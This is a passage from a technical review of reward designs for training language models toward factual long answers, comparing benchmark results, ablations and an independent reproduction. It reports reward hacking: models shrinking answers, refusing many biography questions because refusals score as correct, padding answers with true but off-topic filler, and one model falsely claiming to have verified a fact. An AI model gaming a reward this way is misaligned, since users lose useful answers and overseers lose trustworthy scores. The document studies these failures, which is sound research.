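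The results fit that expectation. The table shows both models before and after training, in the version where the checker read only the final answer, not the thinking passage. FACTS Grounding tests answers about a supplied document, while LongFact and FActScore test what a model knows without one. The last column is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Model and benchmark | Claims per answer | Share of claims correct | Answers without an error | Correct claims per answer |
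|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% | 47.1% → 82.4% | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 38.0% → 74.7% | 20.3 → 10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 5.0% → 44.0% | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 14.2 → 6.2 | 85.2% → 95.4% | 35.0% → 82.3% | 12.1 → 5.9 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 90.5% | 32.0% → 43.0% | 19.7 → 14.4 |
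| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 9.6 | 19.1% → 32.7% | 1.0% → 21.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |

On every benchmark, accuracy rose but the number of claims fell despite the penalty. The drop is most striking for Qwen3-4B on LongFact. About 90% of its claims there were already correct, so it had few errors to remove, but it made half as many claims after training and lost almost half of its correct ones. Wang and colleagues did not report a run without any density reward, so their results don't show whether the penalty prevented a larger fall.

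After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the FActScore questions and MiMo-7B about 20%, by the team's manual count. The evaluation treats an answer with no claims as fully correct, so refusals could account for up to 30 of the 44 percentage points Qwen3-4B gained and nearly all of MiMo-7B's 21. Refusals also lower the average number of claims. If none of Qwen3-4B's refusals contained a claim, its other answers averaged about 7.4 claims, still less than half of the 16.6 it averaged before training.

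Declining to write a biography is often sensible for a model that gets fewer than three in ten claims right, but the reward encourages refusing even when the model could say something useful. The checker's instructions treat disclaimers as sentences that need no evidence, so a plain refusal would pass the accuracy check and earn at least 0.8 if the grader found no fault with its format.

Qwen3-4B kept more detail in another version, in which it summarised its thinking and the checker read the summary. Its answers averaged 14.7 claims on LongFact and 8.0 on FActScore. On FActScore, 75.7% of the claims were correct, or about 6.1 per answer, which is more than before training. MiMo-7B showed no such recovery on FActScore, averaging about 3.1 correct claims per answer in both versions.

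### Two substitutes for the density score

Wang and colleagues describe the short, evasive answers as reward hacking and tried two other ways to prevent them. In the first, a grader saw the current model's answer next to one from the model before training and was told to choose the more informative one, ignoring accuracy. The current model earned a reward of 1 if the grader preferred its answer. In the second, the reward was the number of claims in the current model's answer divided by the number in the earlier model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

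The comparison did not meaningfully raise the number of claims. The ratio did late in training, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the three options on FACTS Grounding, LongFact and FActScore.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparison failed because the original model's long answers contained so many false statements. They think the grader kept choosing the shorter, more accurate answers even though its instructions were to ignore accuracy. They present this as a hypothesis and do not test it. They report how accuracy and claim counts changed during training, but not which answers the grader chose or whether its choices correlated with the errors. A direct test would correct the false statements in the original answers, keep everything else the same, and check whether the grader's choices changed.

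Research on grading makes the explanation plausible. When people rate several qualities of the same thing, their impression of one often affects their scores for the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this effect in twelve language models that scored separate traits of student essays. After adjustment for essay quality, the models' scores on different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26 (range 0.15 to 0.49). The size of the effect depended heavily on the adjustment method, and scoring essays is a different task from comparing two factual answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its graders judge one criterion at a time in its main tests, partly to avoid halo effects.

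Another possible explanation is that the grader took density to mean information per word, which would make a short answer without padding denser than a long one. The term is ambiguous. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes length to encourage "information-dense" answers, while Wang and colleagues wanted density to make answers fuller. The grader may instead have judged as instructed, and the reward for a win may have been too small to offset the risk of an error.

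The ratio's poor accuracy is easier to understand, because the ratio counts all claims, including false ones, and compares them with an answer that may be mostly wrong. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 16.6 claims per answer on FActScore, of which about 4.8 were correct. To match that total, a model with the same knowledge would have to add about twelve claims with little basis in that knowledge. Chen and colleagues' count avoids this problem because only supported claims raise it.

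The same group later combined that count with an all-or-nothing accuracy reward. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared training Qwen3-4B on accuracy alone with training that added two rewards, each weighted 0.1. One was log(1 + F), with F counting supported sentences, and the other rewarded answers preferred to the base model's. Averaged over four tests, adding these rewards raised the number of factual sentences from 11.7 to 19.9, above the base model's 16.0. The share of answers with no unsupported sentences fell from 41.2% to 30.8%, still above the base model's 21.4%.

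The answers were also more complete. The team measured coverage, the share of points on a prepared checklist for each question that an answer includes, with most of the weight on the essential points. Coverage rose only 25%, from 0.334 to 0.418, while the number of factual sentences rose 70%. This fits the team's objection that a count of supported claims does not separate central facts from peripheral ones. However, the team added the count and the preference reward at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the count's effect. On a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the same two additions barely changed the number of factual sentences, from 8.6 to 8.9, both less than half of the base model's 19.4.

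## Scoring whether an answer addresses the question

The Leon Wildes answer, with its correct facts about immigration law, shows how a model can score well on accuracy and detail without answering the question. Chen and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a model recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. If the article contained 100 claims and the checker found them all supported, the precision term would be 0.99 and a detail term with λ at 0.1 would add another 0.46, whatever the question, because neither term measures how well the answer fits it. The extractor that Song and colleagues built for VeriScore receives the question, but uses it only to work out whom or what the answer refers to.

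Amatya and colleagues found milder versions of this in a model they trained with the same method but without the relevance reward. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and earned 0.84 on the precision term. For Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of his first name and surname (0.75). For Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the better-known soprano Kiri Te Kanawa (0.67). In all three answers the model said it had little or no information about the person, but by changing the subject it could still make claims that would pass the check.

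### From answer to verdict

Chen and colleagues added the relevance reward to make such answers score lower. For each answer, the training program sends the base model, which acts as the grader, a prompt containing the question and the answer without its thinking passage. The base model first writes the best answer it can to the question, then chooses the better of the two answers, with no option to call a tie. In the main version of the training, choosing the trained model's answer adds μ = 0.1 to the reward, and choosing the base model's own answer adds nothing.

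The grader is prompted to judge which answer better follows the user's instructions and is of higher quality. It has to state its criteria and explain in detail how each answer meets them or falls short. It should not favour its own answer, let length influence the decision or try to verify factual accuracy, which VeriScore measures in this reward.

Chen and colleagues call this term "answer relevance", but the grader's instructions do not mention relevance or staying on topic. Relevance can affect the grade only through the criteria "instructions" and "quality". An off-topic answer about immigration law would probably lose on those criteria, but so might an on-topic answer that is merely brief or badly organised.

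The two answers are also not independent, because the base model has the trained model's answer in its context when it writes its own and can draw on it. Each comparison generates a new reference, so the four answers in a GRPO group can be compared against four different references.

### Four qualities behind one verdict

A judgment of an answer's overall quality can reflect whether it is on topic, complete, helpful, or generally preferred. An answer is on topic to the extent that its content relates to the question, and complete to the extent that it provides what the question asks for. It is helpful if the person asking can use it for their purpose. General preference is which answer a reader or grader would pick for any reason, including tone and layout.

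Suppose a parent writes, "My six-year-old wants to know why the sky is blue in the daytime and red at sunset. What should I tell her?" The table compares three invented answers.

| Answer | On topic | Complete | Helpful to this parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's because of the way air scatters sunlight." | Yes | No, it leaves both colours unexplained | Barely |
| "Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air bounces the blue around most, so blue reaches us from all over the sky. At sunset the light crosses more air and loses most of its blue, which leaves red. Lord Rayleigh, who worked on this, also helped discover argon and won a Nobel Prize in 1904." | Except for the last sentence | Yes | Yes |
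| "Scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength, so skylight is weighted towards short wavelengths and the direct beam of a low sun towards long ones." | Yes | Yes | No, a six-year-old would not follow it |

A grader comparing the first two answers has to decide whether a digression is worse than an omission, and the prompt includes no rule for this. Graders can also prefer one answer over another when both match in all three columns. For example, two readers might disagree about whether the second answer, without its last sentence, is better in plain text or with a cheerful greeting and bold headings.

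Researchers also use these words inconsistently, so a finding that training preserved helpfulness can mean three different things. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, factual helpfulness means coverage of the correct facts relevant to the question, which is closer to completeness. In *RAG-QA Arena* (2024), which had people and language models compare long answers, helpfulness means information relevant to answering the query. Chen and colleagues measure helpfulness by win rate, which reflects general preference.

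Some evaluations score each quality separately or rank the qualities by priority. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* separately reports recall of relevant facts, the share of supported claims and the win rate. *RAG-QA Arena* instructs raters to compare answers on truthfulness first, to consider helpfulness only if truthfulness does not decide between them, and to declare a tie if they have no preference.

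### What people prefer

Studies of human judgments suggest that general preference is a poor stand-in for relevance. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. The researchers analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 by non-experts from an earlier project. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the non-experts'. The non-experts more often cited conciseness and specific details. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions. Experts in the same field also often disagreed, because they valued different qualities. Xu and colleagues recommend scoring qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of giving one overall score.

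In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled a much larger collection, with 1.3 million human preferences between long answers. On a sample of about 5,000, they tested how well nine qualities predicted which answer people chose. Coherence and completeness were the strongest positive predictors, but relevance, surprisingly, had a negative weight.

This does not mean that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the two answers in each pair may have been about equally relevant, in which case the relevance score would explain little about which one people preferred. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where completely off-topic answers are presumably rare. A grader trained on such preferences may therefore learn little about detecting answers that don't address the question, which the relevance reward has to do.

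*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by training T5-large, a small and now long-outdated model, to answer questions from supplied passages. One version learned from a reward based on people's overall preferences, and another from separate rewards for relevance, accuracy and completeness.

Training with the overall reward reduced factual errors but increased the amount of irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material in the answers. Training with separate rewards produced fewer errors of both kinds. The separate rewards were also easier to predict. The reward model for completeness agreed with human comparisons 70.9% of the time, while the one for overall preference agreed 57.2% of the time, not far above chance.

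There was also a trade-off between relevance and completeness. Without the relevance reward, the answers became about three-quarters longer and scored much higher on completeness, because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the completeness reward, the answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information. Separate rewards let developers set the balance by changing the weights, whereas a single verdict leaves it to the grader each time it compares two answers.

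### Limits of a yes-or-no verdict

Chen and colleagues chose this design because it gives one direct, binary signal of whether training has made answers worse than the base model's. They call it a guardrail. Having the base model write the reference answers and grade in one step also saves computing, because the team does not need a separate server for the references. But it means only the base model can be the grader. They report that this worked reasonably well, and they did not try stronger graders.

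This design is better suited to preventing decline than to encouraging improvement. An answer earns 0.1 if it beats the reference and zero if it doesn't, regardless of the margin. If the four answers in a GRPO group have equal precision and only one beats the reference, its advantage is +0.075 and each of the others' is −0.025. If all four win or all four lose, the relevance reward contributes nothing to the update, even if one answer is much more complete than the rest.

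The reward also omits the reason an answer lost, because it uses only the verdict and not the grader's written comparison, which may identify the exact point the answer missed. The model has to learn by trial and error whether the cause was an omission, a digression or a poor layout.

Because the grader compares the trained model's answer with the base model's, an off-topic answer can still win. If both models lack information about Leon Wildes and fill their answers with immigration law, the grader may rate the trained model's answer higher because it is better written.

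A reference answer full of errors causes a different problem. Besides the invented founder, the base model's answer about Bellevue Hospital had sections on notable people, statistics and awards, and a made-up number of emergency visits a year. The trained model left out the founder and the number of visits, and described the hospital's services more generally. A grader that ignores accuracy, as the prompt instructs, could rate the answer with invented details as more complete. The relevance reward would then penalize the trained model for leaving out details it couldn't give accurately, while the precision term rewarded it for the same choice. However, graders may not follow that instruction, and Wang and colleagues suspected that theirs didn't.

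### Checking relevance claim by claim

A developer could instead check whether each claim is relevant before counting it. SAFE, a method that preceded VeriScore, does this. It splits an answer into claims, replaces vague references with names, and has a language model decide which claims are relevant enough to check. In an example from SAFE's developers, a model responds to a question about the Eiffel Tower by stating that the Nile is in Egypt. The relevance check would remove that claim, so it would not count towards the score.

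Song and colleagues left this step out of VeriScore, partly because of its cost. With GPT-4, the instructions alone for SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. Song and colleagues also never saw a model behave as in the Nile example. When they ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. The rest were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or were not claims at all, so the relevance check caught no true but off-topic facts in this small test.

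Some of these judgments are debatable. In an answer to a question about how the most beautifully decorated castles looked inside, one of the removed claims gave the dates when builders worked on the Castello Maniace in Sicily. Song and colleagues count the claim as relevant because the answer offers the castle as a beautiful example. But the dates do not describe the interior, so another reader could judge the claim irrelevant, as SAFE did.

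Background information seems to be the main difficulty in scoring relevance. Wu and colleagues examined 20 passages that their relevance model had misjudged, and all 20 contained background information. Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter to VeriScore for their evaluation and checked it in their audit of 300 claims. Where the two labellers agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

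Leaving out the relevance check was reasonable when VeriScore only measured the answers of finished models, which were not being trained to raise their scores. Training on the score without the check rewards a model for adding correct but off-topic facts, because a claim about immigration law counts as much as a claim about Wildes. Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant claims like this in many long answers.

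Checking each claim for relevance could change the reward far more than the grader's verdict does. Suppose the Wildes answer contained 30 claims, of which 28 were supported but only 2 of those were about Wildes. Its smoothed precision would be 28/31, or 0.90. If the grader preferred the base model's answer, the model would not receive the extra 0.1 but would keep the 0.90. If only claims that were both supported and relevant counted in the numerator, the score would fall to 2/31, or 0.06. Amatya and colleagues suggest that future work investigate such rewards. Mistakes in the relevance check would then matter more, because the model would lose credit for useful background that the check wrongly removed.

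Checking claims one at a time also cannot show what an answer leaves out. The first answer about the sky would pass, since its only claim is relevant. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this weakness by having GPT-4o remove the most important information from otherwise normal answers. When the question was which tribe Geronimo had led, the edited answer described him as a warrior and spiritual figure but did not name the Apache. Every sentence was still about Geronimo, so a yes-or-no relevance check could accept all of it. Across questions with a single answer, removing the key information barely changed average factual precision, from 82.6% to 82.8%.

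Wanner and colleagues propose grading relevance instead. A language model labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, whether or not the claim is true. These labels help detect answers whose key information is wrong. When GPT-4o edited answers to make the key information false, precision among the vital claims fell from 72.8% to 48.7%, while ordinary precision fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. But when the key information was missing, precision among the vital claims was still 72.2%, because the language model can only label claims that are in the answer.

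To detect omissions, Wanner and colleagues needed a separate list of vital points, which a language model drew up from source documents. The share of these points in the answers fell from 52% to 27% when the key information was missing. For open-ended requests such as biographies, where it is less clear which facts are vital, the share fell only from 41% to 30%.

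## What each part of the combined reward changed, and whether others reproduced it

Chen and colleagues trained five versions of the model with different weights for detail (λ) and relevance (μ) to see what each term contributed. The table compares their average results across six benchmarks with the base model's.

| Reward used in training | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
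|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

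The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's, so the base model's rate is 50% by definition. With about 1,770 prompts across the six benchmarks, each average win rate has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points. That margin is this report's estimate, not the paper's, and it accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. Results would also vary between training runs, but the paper gives a single result for each setting.

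### Where the extra correct facts came from

The paper's abstract describes a reward with three parts and reports 23.1 points less hallucination, 23% more detail and no loss of helpfulness. Those figures are for the main model, which was trained without a detail reward (λ = 0). Someone who read only the abstract would probably attribute the gain in detail to that reward.

The relevance reward did not produce the extra facts either, since the model trained on precision alone made 30.0 supported claims per answer, one more than the main model. It did raise GPT-4o's preference from 43.5% to 54.4%.

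The drop in detail came earlier, when supervised fine-tuning lowered the average to 17.5 supported claims, even though the training examples were generated with instructions to include "as many specific details and examples as possible". GRPO on precision alone then raised the average by 71%, to 30.0.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Chen and colleagues write that training only for factuality led the model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. They may have been referring to earlier experiments. In the published ablation, the smoothed precision term alone restored the lost detail and added more. The fine-tuned model's answers were short and only moderately accurate, so it could raise its score by adding claims in which it had fairly high confidence.

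The main model's answers also contained about half as many unsupported claims as the base model's (10.8 instead of 22.1). They contained fewer claims in total (39.8 instead of 45.6), and the drop in unsupported claims was about twice as large as the rise in supported ones.

The model probably didn't learn many new facts during training, because the search results went to the verifier and the model received only a score. Chen and colleagues think that training brought out details the base model knew but had left out, such as the street address of Bellevue Hospital. Counting details can overstate the gain, however. In the same example, the trained model's answer gives both the address and the founding year twice, and adds that the hospital played a critical role in the COVID-19 pandemic "like many healthcare facilities".

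### What the detail term added

Adding the detail term at λ = 0.01, without the relevance reward, raised supported claims from 30.0 to 38.3 and precision from 69.7% to 74.5%. Chen and colleagues call this counterintuitive, and the small size of the term makes it more so. At that weight, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the precision term, calculated from the average counts in the table, rises from 0.73 to 0.77.

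So the model trained on precision alone could have earned a higher precision reward by answering as the other model did, but it didn't learn to. One possible reason is that the small bonus pushed the other model towards longer answers early in training, and those answers also scored well on precision. Chance may also have played a part, since each model was trained only once.

Supported claims rose by 8.3 per answer and unsupported claims by only 0.4, so about 95% of the net increase in claims passed the check. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. They do not say how many answers they read or how common such statements were. The win rate fell to 36.9%, the lowest of the five.

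With the relevance reward switched on, the detail term produced a more ordinary trade-off. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 added 3.8 supported claims and 2.0 unsupported ones, and lowered precision by one point and win rate by 2.6 points. Raising it to 0.1 brought supported claims to 44.2, 88% more than the base model, and precision was still 22 points higher than the base model's. But at that setting, GPT-4o picked the base model's answers more often than not.

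About 71% of the net additional claims between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 were supported, close to the 73% among the claims the main model already made. This fits the threshold derived earlier: when λ is 0.1, an answer of this size gains from any claim with more than a 62% chance of passing. The 71% figure also suggests that the relevance reward kept the model from relying as heavily on safe generalities, since the extra claims were now ordinary ones that could be wrong.

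Chen and colleagues consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable. They recommend λ = 0 to developers who want more accurate answers that stick to the question, and λ = 0.01 to those who want fuller answers that sometimes include related information. At λ = 0.1 they see reward hacking return, though less severely than with precision alone. However, the win rate was 45.7% at λ = 0.1 and 43.5% with precision alone, which is too small a difference to establish that the hacking was less severe.

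### What the relevance term restored

Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points but lowered precision by 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer. Adding it when the detail term was also present, at 0.01, raised the win rate by 14.9 points but lowered precision by 7.4 points and supported claims by 5.5 per answer. These larger drops make sense if many of the claims the detail term added were true but off-topic, because discouraging them would raise the win rate and lower both factual scores.

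The reward for winning a comparison was 0.1, about the same as the gain from turning four unsupported claims into supported ones in a 40-claim answer. This was evidently enough to change how the model answered, and the change also appeared in the test verdicts, which came from a different grader with a different prompt.

Chen and colleagues treat a win rate above 50% as evidence that the answers stayed relevant and helpful, but GPT-4o compared how well the answers followed the instructions overall, and its preferences had little to do with accuracy or detail. The fine-tuned model won 51.0% of comparisons with 17.5 supported claims per answer, while the model with 38.3 supported claims per answer won 36.9%. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B won 55.0% and 68.0% of comparisons against their non-reasoning counterparts, even though they were less precise than those counterparts.

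The main model's 54.4% is therefore good evidence that accuracy training did not make the answers less appealing to GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence about relevance, which nobody measured separately in these runs. Counting the supported claims that were also on topic would have shown directly whether the relevance reward removed the digressions or just made the answers read better.

### Results on each benchmark

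Results differ greatly between the six sets of prompts, which the averages don't show. The next table shows how the main model's results changed from the base model through fine-tuning to the end of GRPO.

| Benchmark | Precision, base → final | Supported claims, base → fine-tuned → final | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (questions about specific objects) | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 26.2 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
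| FAVA (information-seeking questions) | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 18.5 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| Alpaca Fact (fact-seeking instructions) | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 22.9 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 8.9 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard (difficult questions checked by people) | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 7.1 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard (user prompts that often led models to hallucinate) | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 21.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

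Precision rose by 19 to 33 points on every benchmark, but the gain in detail depended on the kind of question. It was close to zero on LongFact and FAVA, where GRPO only recovered what fine-tuning had lost, and around 20% on Alpaca Fact and FactBench-Hard. On Factory-Hard, the number of supported claims more than doubled, and this benchmark accounts for about 42% of the total gain. Without it, the average increase over the base model would be about 13%.

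(The six base-model figures average 24.1, not the 23.5 that Chen and colleagues report. If the individual figures are right, the overall gain is about 20% instead of 23%.)

Factory-Hard is also where the gain is hardest to interpret. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, had a precision of 54.8% and made 20.2 supported claims per answer. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, had a precision of 22.3% and made 10.9 supported claims per answer. The smaller model is unlikely to know more about obscure subjects. On biographies, where a general statement is less likely to pass for an answer, DeepSeek-V3 made more supported claims than the trained model, 24.0 against 14.8.

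A plausible explanation is that the trained model responded to hard questions with background it could state safely. Its 47.1% win rate on Factory-Hard was the lowest of the six benchmarks, which fits this explanation, but the figure is within the margin of error of 50%. Chen and colleagues do not break down the claims on this benchmark, so the explanation remains a guess.

The overall win rate also varied by benchmark. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model clearly won on LongFact and biographies, but its win rate on the other four benchmarks averaged 50.4%, effectively a tie. LongFact may have been easier because the synthetic training prompts were partly modelled on its questions.

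### Comparison with DPO

The model trained with DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main GRPO model, with 25.7 supported claims per answer. However, its win rate was only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that offline training improves precision but lowers overall quality, and that their online method avoids this loss of quality.

The two models also differ in what they were trained to improve, though. Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision, and no grader judged which answer was better overall. It is fairer to compare DPO with GRPO trained on precision alone, which had a precision of 69.7%, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%. About 6 of the 17 points separating the two models' win rates came with the switch from DPO to GRPO, and the other 11 came with the relevance reward.

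A developer could add relevance to DPO by keeping only pairs in which a grader also prefers the more precise answer. Chen and colleagues did not try this, so their results do not show that a good win rate requires online training. The question matters in practice because the DPO run used 16 GPUs, while GRPO used 40 for training and generating answers and another 32 for the checker.

### Whether the thinking passage helped

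The project's goal was to teach a model to reason about facts, but these runs don't show whether the reasoning mattered, because every trained model wrote a thinking passage before its answer. A model trained with the same reward to answer directly might have done as well.

Chen and colleagues instead describe the model's thinking passages and answers. Both grew sharply longer early in GRPO training and then levelled off. The team hypothesises that the model first learned to write more and then refined its strategies. They also had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label the strategies in the thinking passages. The labels often included synthesis, summary, explanation, definition and comparison, whereas passages written for mathematics and code rely more on calculation, backtracking and checking. Llama also rated how much each passage helped, and gave the vast majority 9 out of 10. Chen and colleagues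 kept those ratings out of their main results because Llama may have no reliable way to judge this.

The Bellevue example is a reason for caution. In its thinking passage, the trained model writes that the hospital's address should be correct "as I've verified it before", but it had no search tool and nothing to check the address against. The sentence imitates the handwritten demonstrations and could appear whether or not the address was right.

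### A shorter reproduction

In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of the method in their comparison of five approaches to factuality training. They kept the original base model, group size and learning rate, and used the fine-tuning examples that Chen and colleagues had released. They also used 3,706 of the 4,000 reinforcement learning prompts, which they recovered from the DPO pairs.

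Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps of GRPO, about 11% of the roughly 3,706 they estimate for the original. They also trained only a small adapter, a set of added weights that leaves the model's own weights unchanged, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. The first run by Amatya and colleagues used two GPUs and left out the relevance term, so it corresponds to the version trained on precision alone. The table shows its results beside those published for the main model.

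| Measure | Chen and colleagues | Amatya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Precision, Alpaca Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims, Alpaca Fact | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The two teams evaluated the base model differently, so their starting figures differ and only the changes are comparable. In the reproduction attempt, precision rose by about a tenth as much as Chen and colleagues reported, and detail fell instead of rising.

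This does not refute the original result, and Amatya and colleagues do not claim that it does. They had predicted a much smaller gain than the published one. The average reward barely rose during their run, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, while individual batches fluctuated by as much as 0.9. The model had therefore learned little of what the reward was meant to teach. They say the run limits only what the method can be expected to achieve with a tenth of the budget.

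Another method in the same study, FactAlign, shows that a scaled-down rerun can be misleading. Amatya and colleagues tested the trained model that FactAlign's developers had released, and it beat its base model by 2.7 points on a combined score of precision and recall. When they retrained the method themselves, on a smaller model and without part of the original data mix, the score fell by 2.6 points. Without the result from the released model, the retraining would have looked like a failure to replicate.

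The length of the run does not fully explain the difference, because the results already differed after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. On biographies, Amatya and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced supported claims from 12.0 to 10.3, a drop of 14%, which was proportionally the same as in Chen and colleagues' work. But precision barely changed, from 35.1% to 35.3%, whereas in the original work it had risen from 25.9% to 36.5%. On Alpaca Fact, precision went from 61.8% to 61.6% in the reproduction, compared with a gain of 10 points in the original.

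So the loss of detail reappeared without the gain in precision, in a stage that the 400-step limit did not affect. The team's testing method may partly explain this. In training, every response contained the required thinking passage and answer. In the tests, where the model received only the question, 83% of its biographies and 60% of its Alpaca Fact responses contained both. The tests also limited the whole response to 1,024 tokens (very roughly 750 words), which could have cut short some answers that followed a long thinking passage. Amatya and colleagues did not isolate these effects.

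### The relevance term in the reproduction

Amatya and colleagues then repeated the run with the relevance reward included, using different hardware but keeping everything else unchanged. The results were almost the same.

| Measure | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Precision, Alpaca Fact | 63.1% | 62.5% |
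| Supported claims, Alpaca Fact | 18.2 | 17.7 |

All the long-form scores differed by less than two points, including those that count only relevant claims. The grader preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, so the term added only about 0.03 to the average reward.

This is little evidence for or against the 10.9-point rise in win rate that Chen and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also saw almost no effect of the relevance reward on precision or the number of supported claims, and Amatya and colleagues did not report a win rate for this method on a common set of prompts. They did check the relevance of individual claims, which bears on the question, and found no benefit, but neither reward term was likely to produce a visible benefit after so little training.

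### How much of the detail was on topic

The same study measured how often answers contain true claims that do not address the prompt, which Chen and colleagues had described but not measured. Amatya and colleagues call these filler claims and found them in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with the combined reward. Answers with more filler claims received higher rewards on average, because the relevance reward was too small to offset the precision term.

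The filler can't be attributed to the reward, because the base model already digresses. The methods that produced long answers each included filler claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies (36% to 46%), and this model was at the bottom of that range. But the reward does little to discourage digression, and the falling win rates in Chen and colleagues' ablation suggest that longer training might make it worse.

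When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell for every method that wrote long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca Fact. For the model trained with the combined reward, the effect went in opposite directions relative to the base model.

| Precision | Base model | Trained with the combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, all claims | 35.1% | 34.2% |
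| Biographies, after filtering | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Alpaca Fact, all claims | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Alpaca Fact, after filtering | 49.1% | 47.1% |

On biographies, the trained model lost less from filtering than any other method that wrote long answers, and it moved ahead of the base model. On Alpaca Fact, it lost the most and fell behind the base model. None of these differences from the base model is statistically significant. The losses from filtering are upper bounds, because the filter often removed claims that the human labellers considered relevant.

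The trained model's one significant improvement was a rise from 0.325 to 0.342 in the combined score of precision and recall on biographies after filtering. This improvement disappears under a slightly different assumption about how many facts a complete biography needs.

### Short questions

Chen and colleagues tested only long answers. Amatya and colleagues also tested two sets of short questions, and the trained model did markedly worse on these in ways that long-form scores would not show.

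On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the share answered correctly fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Part of the drop came from the model declining to answer more often (36.8% of questions, up from 10.8%), but its accuracy on the questions it attempted also fell, from 46.6% to 36.6%.

On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about specific facts, the change went the other way. The base model declined 81.2% of the questions, while the model trained for factuality declined 41.4%. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but wrong answers more than tripled, from 15.4% to 53.4%.

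Both changes appeared before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not cause them. After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and declined 41.6% of the SimpleQA questions. GRPO then changed 38 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong. The fine-tuning examples are a more likely cause, since all of them are long answers written under an instruction to give as many details as possible. The model's SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the base model's, and few responses on either benchmark followed the format it had learned. An obvious thing to try would be adding short questions to the fine-tuning data, including some that the model should decline.

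### The combined reward as a baseline

Two other teams used rewards based on this work to train baselines for their own methods. Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore as the reward for one baseline but checked claims against stored documents instead of live search results. *Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, comes closer to testing the combined reward. Its baseline adds all three terms (precision, detail and relevance), and it covers five models.

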